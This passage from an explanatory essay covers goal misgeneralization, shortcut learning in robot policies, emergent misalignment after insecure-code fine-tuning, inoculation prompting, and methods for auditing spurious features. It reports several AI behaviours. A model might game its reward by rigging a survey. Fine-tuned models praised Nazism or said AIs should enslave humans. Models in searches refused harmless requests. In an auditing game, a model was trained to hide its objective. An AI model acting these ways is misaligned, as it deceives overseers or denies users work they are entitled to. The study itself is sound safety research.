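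A low value of the measure does not guarantee safety. With weights of 0.9 for clicks and 0.1 for smiles, the measure falls to 0.09. But rigging the survey still scores 0.91 on the mixture, which is higher than good service scores, so an AI that maximises the mixture will rig the survey. The measure shows how much the candidates conflict, but people still have to decide which one they meant.

The measure also depends on which candidates are on the list. In the interview, Armstrong discusses images in which one handwritten digit stands above an identical one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the image. A reader of the essay raises the separate concern that in a brain-like system, features would hold to different degrees and the reward might not match any of them exactly. Armstrong suggests that an AI should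 become more cautious or ask people for advice when the measure is high, which requires the AI to have a list of candidates.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy so that it receives more of them. The agent doesn't have to represent the reward at all, and most trained agents don't keep a list of possible rewards.

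Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their formal definition is behavioural and compares how probable the agent's actions would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable they would be if it were an unoptimised device. The agent has misgeneralized if pursuit of a reward explains its actions better and it still scores badly on the intended reward.

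Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

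During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that learned "go right" would earn the same rewards as one that learned "get the coin". The researchers expect agents to learn such a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The small gap could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so a success rate above one half doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that calculation predicted, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

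When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and also trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level. This agent later coped with coins anywhere in the level, even when they were outside that area.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse through a maze to find cheese. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner during training went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large.

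In another maze experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Either choice fitted the training data, because the rewarded object had been both yellow and a line. In a different maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Unlike the yellow line, the keys were a means to the reward, and the test changed how scarce they were.

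Saying that the CoinRun agents learned a bundled goal would label their behavior without explaining it. An agent that had merged the coin with the end of the level should be drawn at least somewhat to a coin by itself, but these agents mostly ran past it. A shortcut from the layout of the level to "go right" explains this more simply. It is also hard to say which representation contains the goal, because each agent's two parts learned different things. The critic, which estimated future reward, learned to value a location, while the actor, which chose moves, learned to move in a direction.

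### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

More recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Developers build them on models that already handle images and text, so one might expect them to understand the instructions.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three robot policies trained on a collection of over a million demonstrations. In a simulation, all three were told to put a spoon on a towel but tried to pick up a Coke can. The training data included both tasks, but in different parts of the collection with their own scenes. For a test with a real robot arm, the training data always paired one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with another. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera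 in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction.

Xing and colleagues use information theory to explain how combining datasets creates such a link. Let $u$ be what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ what should not, such as the camera angle. Suppose two equally large datasets have no instructions or angles in common, while instruction and angle vary independently within each. The angle then gives exactly one bit of information about the instruction, because it reveals which dataset the example came from. As a fraction of the average information in $u$ and $v$, this is

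$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of instructions and angles within the two datasets, in bits. With one instruction and one angle in each dataset, $C = 0$ and the fraction is 1. With eight equally common instructions and eight equally common angles in each, every one of the four quantities contributes 3 bits, so $C = 12$ and the fraction is 0.25.

The formula overstates how much variety helps, because the angle still reveals the dataset with certainty. In the simulations, variety within each dataset generally reduced shortcuts. But when the researchers increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own position, one model's success in the crossed cases fell to zero.

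Adding data that connect the two datasets worked better. For the real arm, the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. The score for shortcut use, which people assigned by watching the robot, fell from 0.6 to 0. Success in the crossed cases rose from 0.2 to 0.75, even though the new data didn't include those cases. Seeing one task from both positions apparently made the camera position a less useful signal for the other tasks.

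The data are only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, showing each task from a different camera angle, and then swapped the angles. They counted how often a robot followed the instruction and how often it attempted the task paired with that angle in training. They also tried a new training method called task scrubbing, which uses a small classifier to try to identify the task from the model's representation of the image and changes that representation to make the classifier fail.

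| Model | Followed the angle | After scrubbing | Followed the instruction | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

SmolVLA never followed the angle, but it seldom completed the right task either. The method was unreliable for π<sub>0.5</sub>. One of three training runs still produced a model that followed the angle about 90 per cent of the time, and π<sub>0.5</sub>'s average success with the original angles fell from 66 to 45 per cent.

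The strength of the cue also mattered. In an experiment on a real robot, a cup's colour during training indicated whether to place it on the left or the right. In the crossed cases, a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour 17.5 per cent of the time. When a blue towel in the background accompanied one of the colours in training, the rate rose to 100 per cent. Each condition had only one trained model and 20 trials per combination, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

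Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside the models. They recorded the activity $h$ that a model used to choose a movement in a crossed case, and compared it with two reference points from training, $c_{\text{task}}$ for the same instruction and $c_{\text{cue}}$ for the same camera angle:

$$\text{action margin} = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

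If the activity is 3 units from the first point and 1 unit from the second, and the points are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the activity is closer to the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the margin closely tracked how often the robots took the shortcut (rank correlation 0.83).

The researchers then blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. Images pushed the activity towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers, but in the models that took shortcuts this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

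After scrubbing, the models relied more on the instruction, but they still had the information about the cue, since a new probe could identify the task from the image representation. This is good evidence that the failure depended mainly on which signal controlled the action. "Bundle" describes the training data well, because task and angle always occurred together, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the models.

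### When training one trait brings others with it

Co-occurrence can cause a model to learn the wrong one of two features. It can also cause a model to acquire a second trait when developers train only the first.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazi ideology or saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. They call this effect emergent misalignment. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time.

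One explanation is that hidden flaws and malicious opinions come from the same kinds of people in the text that language models first learn from. The model could have an internal signal for malice that influences both, and training on insecure code could strengthen it. In a simplified example, let the tendency to write insecure code be $A = p + a$ and the tendency to give malicious advice be $B = p + b$, where $p$ is the shared signal, $a$ and $b$ affect only one trait each, and all three start at 0. If training raises $A$ to 1 in small steps, $p$ and $a$ both rise to 0.5 because they affect $A$ equally. $B$ also rises to 0.5, although no training example contained malicious advice. Without the shared signal, $B$ would have stayed at 0.

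The controls fit this explanation. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests from users who explicitly wanted it, for example for teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. The researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the model perceives behind the answers, which is innocent in this control.

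Two further results suggest that the link comes from early training. A base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its misalignment is hard to measure because it answered everything with code. A script that displays "join my cult", for example, could count as either bad code or a malicious opinion. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. These sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

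But the bundle can't contain every bad trait. Models that the researchers trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, and models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. The timing doesn't perfectly fit a single shared signal either. In the invented model, both traits rise together from the start, but in the experiments the secure and insecure models diverged in coding behaviour before they diverged in misalignment.

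Bundled features do not adequately explain a related result in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had the resulting model generate number sequences. They removed every sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, including 666, 911 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training a model on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. Something in those sequences must have carried the trait, but nobody could identify a feature that people associate with malice, so saying that the numbers and the trait form a bundle would only restate the result.

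Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which also distinguishes it from the CoinRun agent's behaviour. A model that gives malicious answers on many subjects isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything. The experiments show that the effects of training can spread from one trait to others, but the mechanism is still partly unknown.

### Inoculation prompting

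If the shared signal spreads the damage, developers could try to activate it by other means during training, so that the model can fit the training data without strengthening it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt, the text that sets out how a language model should behave. They train on the flawed data, then remove the instruction.

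In the invented model, suppose the instruction adds an amount $s$ to the shared signal during training. Training then has to supply only the rest, so $p$ and $a$ each rise to $(1-s)/2$. Once the instruction is gone, the tendency to give malicious advice is also

$$B = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

It is 0.5 without an instruction, 0.2 if $s = 0.6$, and 0 if $s = 1$. A useful skill in the same data would still improve, unless the instruction already produces it.

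Experiments are consistent with the prediction that stronger instructions work better. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remained afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model on each one. But finding a strong one may be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted traits, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten new wordings, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

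Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, tested models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. The models showed no emergent misalignment when they had no system prompt or were told in it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The misalignment returned easily when the prompt was "You are evil". The same would happen in the invented model, since such a prompt activates the shared signal.

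It would not predict that "You write secure code" also brought back some of the misalignment, since nothing in that sentence suggests malice. The models may have learned to link the coding tasks with the malicious instruction because the two always appeared together during inoculation. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone.

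## Methods for finding bundled features

Ordinary tests can miss a bundled feature when the auditor doesn't already suspect it. Showing a classifier a cow on a beach can reveal whether it relies on grass, but an auditor who has never thought about the background has no reason to run that test. The available methods differ mainly in how much the auditor must know in advance. Some require the auditor to name both features, and others require neither.

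### Building crossed cases

The most direct test requires the most knowledge, because the auditor must first name the two features that may be bundled. The auditor then finds or makes inputs that have each feature without the other, and records the network's answers separately for the two kinds of input. If no suitable photographs exist, an image generator can often produce suitable images.

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to test a version of CLIP they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. They suspected that the classifier linked firemen with fire trucks, which often appear together in ImageNet photographs. They generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions. They tested two other suspected links the same way.

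| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct without the addition | Correct with it | Wrong label after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The loss of accuracy may overstate the effect of the suspected link, because people take up space in a picture and may make the bird smaller, whatever they are wearing. The wrong labels are better evidence of the link, because a crowded picture alone would not lead a network to label it "fire truck". Other ImageNet networks were also less accurate when firemen were present, but to very different degrees. AlexNet, an early network, recognised 4.6 per cent of the peafowl, while the more recent Swin-B recognised 81.5 per cent.

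These tests cover only one of the two cases where one feature appears without the other. Pictures of firemen without a truck show that firemen can be enough to produce the label. An auditor would have to show the network fire trucks without firemen to find out whether firemen are also necessary.

Generated pictures can also mislead an auditor, because the generator may have learned the same correlation as the classifier. If it adds a fire truck whenever someone asks for firemen, the auditor can't use its pictures to test how the classifier responds to firemen without a truck.

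### Measuring a list of suspects

Thirty suspected features form 435 pairs, too many to build crossed cases (examples with one feature but not the other) for each pair. A common alternative is to train a separate probe for each feature, but a probe for one feature can succeed by detecting another that occurs with it.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, developed a method that considers all the suspects together. The auditor supplies inputs with a label for each suspected feature and for the outcome that the network predicts. ICON then divides the variance of a layer's activity, meaning how much the activity differs between inputs, into shares:

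$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Here $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share that ICON assigns to feature $c_k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that no feature explains. The outcome counts as one of the features.

ICON first finds the weighted combination of features and the weighted combination of the layer's numbers that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair and repeats the process until a new pair would add very little. It then divides what each pair explains among the features, starting with the one that has the largest weight. That feature gets credit for everything it can explain, and each later feature only for what it adds.

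Suppose sex alone explains 30 per cent of the variance, income alone explains 12 per cent, and the two together explain 32 per cent. If sex has the larger weight, ICON assigns 30 per cent to sex and 2 per cent to income, and leaves 68 per cent unexplained. Separate probes would make income look much more important because they would assign it the full 12 per cent.

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with a probe on skin-cancer classifiers. They inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the test photographs and examined a network trained without it. As they increased the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test data from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe assigned the lens up to 12 per cent of the total importance, while ICON always assigned it less than 1 per cent in the last two layers. For networks trained on photographs with the lens, ICON's figure for the output rose to 43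 per cent as the lens became more common among the melanoma photographs.

The researchers also examined a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other people. Its accuracy was 60.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. This supports ICON's result, since the network lost most of its advantage over guessing.

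The rule that prevents false alarms can also hide half of a bundle. Suppose a signal is the sum of two features with equal variance, and their correlation in the auditor's data is $r$. If ICON considers the first feature first, it assigns the shares

$$\frac{1+r}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-r}{2}$$

When the two features are uncorrelated, each gets 50 per cent. When their correlation is 0.9, the first gets 95 per cent and the second 5 per cent, even though the signal uses both equally. An auditor looking for bundles therefore needs data with many cases where one feature appears without the other, although ICON can run without such cases.

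Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON cannot identify a feature outside the list. A large share of unexplained variance suggests that the list is missing a feature, but it can also mean that the network represents a listed feature in a way that a linear method cannot detect. In a network that predicted people's age from brain scans, about 22 per cent of the variance in the output remained unexplained after the researchers included age and 30 other features.

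### Searching for a kind of failure

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a search tool for auditors who know what kind of mistake to look for but not what triggers it. The paper studies post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers usually combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn to associate a behaviour with incidental features of the dataset that taught it.

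The auditor gives SURF a description of a misplaced behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also has a large collection of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". It then repeats four steps:

1. It draws up to five attributes at random for each new prompt.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of them. SURF typically produces 360 prompts in each round.
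3. The model under test answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the misplaced behaviour.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and makes their attributes more likely in the next round.

The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores $s_j$ of the kept prompts that have it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \,:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

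where $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind prompt $j$. Suppose SURF has kept two prompts. One scored 90 and was a question about arithmetic, and the other scored 60 and was a question in Russian. The weights are then 150 for "question", 90 for "arithmetic" and 60 for "Russian", so SURF next draws these attributes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

Murray and colleagues describe a failure in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It clearly had the right answer, so something about the question must have triggered the denial. The researchers then tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each.

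| Question | Answers that denied the sum |
|---|---|
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is this true: 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

They found no clear pattern in the wording. Haiku also denied most other small sums, but tended to accept those where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. So SURF can lead an auditor to a failure that occurs reliably without revealing which feature causes it.

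Murray and colleagues searched seven models for five kinds of misplaced behaviour. Each search produced 75 final results, and the table shows the percentage that had the behaviour. "Cold analysis" means focusing on a task while ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Cold analysis | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
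|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |

These figures measure the search's success, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. A score of 100 means that, after many rounds of searching, every prompt SURF ended up with produced a failure. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the table, so the results are weak evidence about current products. When the researchers rephrased the best prompts and sampled new answers, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of cases, so they were not just accidents of wording. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude made the failures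 much rarer.

SURF can find only kinds of failure that someone has described, and only when its list of attributes can express the triggers. A low score is also hard to interpret. For mathematics, Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may really have learned when to use it, or that the search may have been less effective.

### Tracing a failure to training data

If the training data are available, researchers can use TURF, a second tool from the same paper, to find what may have triggered a failure. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all their post-training data.

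TURF searches a model's training data for the prompt attribute that may have triggered a failure. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each training response, and TURF groups similar prompt descriptions together. Given a failure, one language model describes the faulty response without being told what was wrong with it, and another picks the descriptions that best explain the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 closest matches among the descriptions of training responses and counts how many of the accompanying prompts belong to each group. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count.

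Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in response to questions unrelated to programming. TURF identified formal, elaborate vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from one dataset of coding tasks.

The language model Tülu 3 makes a mistake similar to assuming that all swans are white. It sometimes says that Ai2, the research institute that made it, also made other companies' models. Its training data include 220 prompts that teach it who made it. Every AI model in those prompts was made by Ai2, so the prompts didn't teach Tülu 3 to separate being an AI model from being made by Ai2.

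TURF's counts are correlations, so the tool could identify the wrong feature if the coding prompts are long as well as formal. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which Murray and colleagues did for another failure. About 250 training examples contained questions that credited an invention to the wrong person, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the correct response was to deny the claim. After training on these examples, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

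The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about true inventions. Using either fewer false inventions or more true ones reduced the wrongful denials, and the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims. The 250 examples belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to disagree with users when appropriate. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also reduced wrongful denials, so the failure came partly from an interaction between different groups of examples.

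Once TURF suggests a trigger, an auditor can also build a crossed case by editing prompts. In one mathematics dataset used to train Tülu 3, many problems contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and many responses used mathematical software that the finished model cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to other problems without changing their meaning, the model wrote code for this software 50 per cent more often. It made up the software's output, and its accuracy fell.

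TURF needs the training data, which most companies don't publish. Murray and colleagues also traced failures only to the supervised examples, but Tülu 3 was later trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthened some of the unwanted behaviors and weakened others.

### Reading a classifier's weights

Păduraru and colleagues' suspicion about firemen came from a method called BEE (WASP in an earlier version). They claim it can find learned correlations even if the data contain no counterexample. The auditor supplies only the labelled dataset and the class names.

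BEE uses CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so the phrase "fire truck" lies in a similar direction to pictures of fire trucks. BEE adds a final layer with one list of weights for each class, starts each list at CLIP's representation of the class name, and then trains the layer on the labelled pictures. The weights for "fire truck" move towards whatever helps to identify that class in the data, which may include firemen.

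To find out where the weights have moved, BEE collects phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures. It removes phrases related to any class, such as "truck", and scores the rest. For class $k$, with trained weights $w_k$, and a phrase with representation $c$, the score is

$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot c \;-\; \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot c$$

The second term is the phrase's lowest similarity to any class. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and a lowest similarity of 0.05, it scores 0.25. "Outdoors", with similarities of 0.20 and 0.18, scores only 0.02 because it hardly distinguishes between the classes. BEE reports the highest-scoring phrases as suspected spurious features.

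Păduraru and colleagues tested their claim by removing every crossed case from the training data for three tasks. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for associating BEE's phrases with one class more than another. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Training method | Birds | Blond hair | Offensive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Penalty on random unrelated phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
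| Penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

BEE improved on random phrases for birds and comments, which suggests that it had found features the classifiers relied on. For blond hair, BEE made almost no difference. Even in the better results, finding some of the right phrases still left many errors.

BEE does not need crossed cases in the new dataset, but it probably benefits from those in CLIP's training data. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, which presumably included firemen without trucks and trucks without firemen. If CLIP represented the phrases for firemen and trucks in nearly the same way, BEE could not treat firemen as a separate feature. The score also depends only on the final weights, not on how far they moved, so a link that CLIP already had could rank highly. Păduraru and colleagues say that BEE does not try to separate such links from new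 ones.

The method also misses anything that the captions don't mention, such as the traces of image compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied. If the filter wrongly treats a phrase as part of a class, it removes the phrase before BEE can score it.

### Inspecting and removing internal features

The next method doesn't require the auditor to name a suspect in advance, only to recognise an irrelevant feature on seeing it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call it SHIFT. It uses sparse autoencoders to break a language model's activity into latents, then measures how much each latent affects a classifier built on that model. The effect of latent $a$ on input $x$ is

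$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If setting a latent to zero lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the latent's effect is $-\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9 \approx 0.41$. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues use an approximation that estimates many effects at once.

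A person then reads passages that strongly activate each latent with a large effect and decides which latents are irrelevant to the task. The researchers set those latents to zero. They can also retrain the classifier on the original data afterwards, because removing latents may make it worse at the intended task.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Of the 67 latents important to the classifier, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that responded to language about women. They evaluated SHIFT on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

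| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT therefore did almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled crossed cases to correct the classifier. This also shows that the language model had not merged gender with profession. If it had, removing the gender latents would have removed the information about profession too. It is less clear how well SHIFT would work on an unfamiliar assumption. The researchers had built the training data themselves, so they knew that gender was the problem, and gender is easy for people to recognise. SHIFT also misses whatever the autoencoders fail to capture, which was 1 to 15 per cent of the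 variance in the model's activity.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of how well an autoencoder separates features, and the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) adopted the same approach. Instead of asking a person, the researchers train a probe to detect the spurious feature and remove the latents that affect the probe most. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

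$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

The $A$s are the classifier's accuracy before removal, its accuracy after removal, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The same formula gives $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$ for the figures that Marks and colleagues obtained without retraining.

Unlike the original, the automatic version needs labels for the spurious feature. It can therefore show that an autoencoder would let somebody remove a known feature, but not that anybody would have found it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines SAEBench's measures, notes that this measure uses only two datasets.

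*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to find features in an image classifier that may be spurious, without using a probe or a person's judgement. The method maps the links between concepts inside the network and looks for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with the class in an unbiased set of images. If a concept the network relies on often occurs with the class, the method treats it as causal. The result depends heavily on the choice of images. If the supposedly unbiased set still shows most cows on pasture, the method would treat grass as a causal feature of cows.

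### Training models to disagree

An auditor can also ask what the training data leave undecided, without naming any features. Lee, Yao and Finn's method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, known as DivDis, trains a network with several output layers, each of which learns its own rule. All the rules must fit the labelled training data, but training rewards them for giving independent answers on a second set of unlabelled inputs. For two rules with answers $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, training in outline minimises

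$$\text{error}_1 + \text{error}_2 + \lambda\, I(\hat{y}_1; \hat{y}_2)$$

where the errors come from the labelled data and the constant $\lambda$ sets the importance of independence. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one rule's answers on the unlabelled data reveal about the other's.

To illustrate with the four rules for recognising cows, suppose all four combinations of cow and grass are equally common among the unlabelled photographs.

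| Pair of rules | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both follow the grass | 1 bit |
| One follows the cow, the other requires both features | 0.31 bits |
| One requires both features, the other accepts either | 0.12 bits |
| One follows the cow, the other follows the grass | 0 bits |

All these pairs fit the training data perfectly, but the last has the lowest mutual information, so training favours it. The auditor can look at photographs on which the rules disagree, such as a cow on sand, and decide which answer is right. The method doesn't label the rules, so people have to work out from the photographs that one responds to cows and the other to grass, and they might not succeed with less familiar features.

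DivDis also needs crossed cases, such as cows on sand, among the unlabelled photographs. If those photographs also contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, all accurate rules agree on them and DivDis cannot separate the rules. Even when DivDis works, it shows what a network could have learned from the data, but not what an existing network did learn. That can still be useful before training. For example, Armstrong's measure of reward splintering requires a list of possible goals, and rules that disagree could supply some of them.

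Later methods for finding spurious correlations without naming them include those of Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) and Zare and Nguyen (2024). Păduraru and colleagues criticise these methods for only dividing a dataset into easy and hard examples. This division can help developers improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but they still have to guess what makes the hard examples hard. If the correlation is perfect in the dataset, there may be no hard examples that reveal it.

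The following table compares the methods, starting with those that require the auditor to know most about the features.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the auditor learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed cases | both features and examples of each without the other | how the network answers when they separate | features that nobody thought to vary |
| ICON | a list of features and labelled examples | how much of a layer's activity each feature explains | features not on the list, or the weaker half of a bundle |
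| SURF | a description of a kind of failure | prompts that reliably cause it | failures that nobody described, and often the exact trigger |
| TURF | a failure and the training data | a likely trigger and its source | causes outside the examples it searches |
| BEE | a labelled dataset and class names | phrases that the classifier links to a class | features without a caption, or that CLIP has merged |
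| SHIFT | autoencoders and a person's judgement | latents that affect the answers, and the effect of removing them | features that the autoencoders don't separate or the person doesn't recognise |
| DivDis | labelled data and unlabelled crossed cases | inputs on which equally accurate rules disagree | the names of the features, and which rule an existing network uses |

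## Whether finding bundles amounts to an audit of a model's goals

Suppose an auditor finds that a customer-service model treats smiles and survey clicks as one thing. The developers would want to know this before the model learns to rig the survey. The case for auditing a model's goals in this way has five premises, which no publication seems to set out together:

1. The auditor can locate the representation on which the model's choice of what to pursue depends.
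2. The auditor can list the features that this representation may combine.
3. The auditor can detect a bundle before its features separate in use.
4. The auditor can tell spurious bundles from sound ones.
5. Somebody can do something useful with the finding.

### Locating what a model pursues

The most direct evidence comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to hide its beliefs. Three of four teams that looked for the objective found it, according to *AuditBench*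 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

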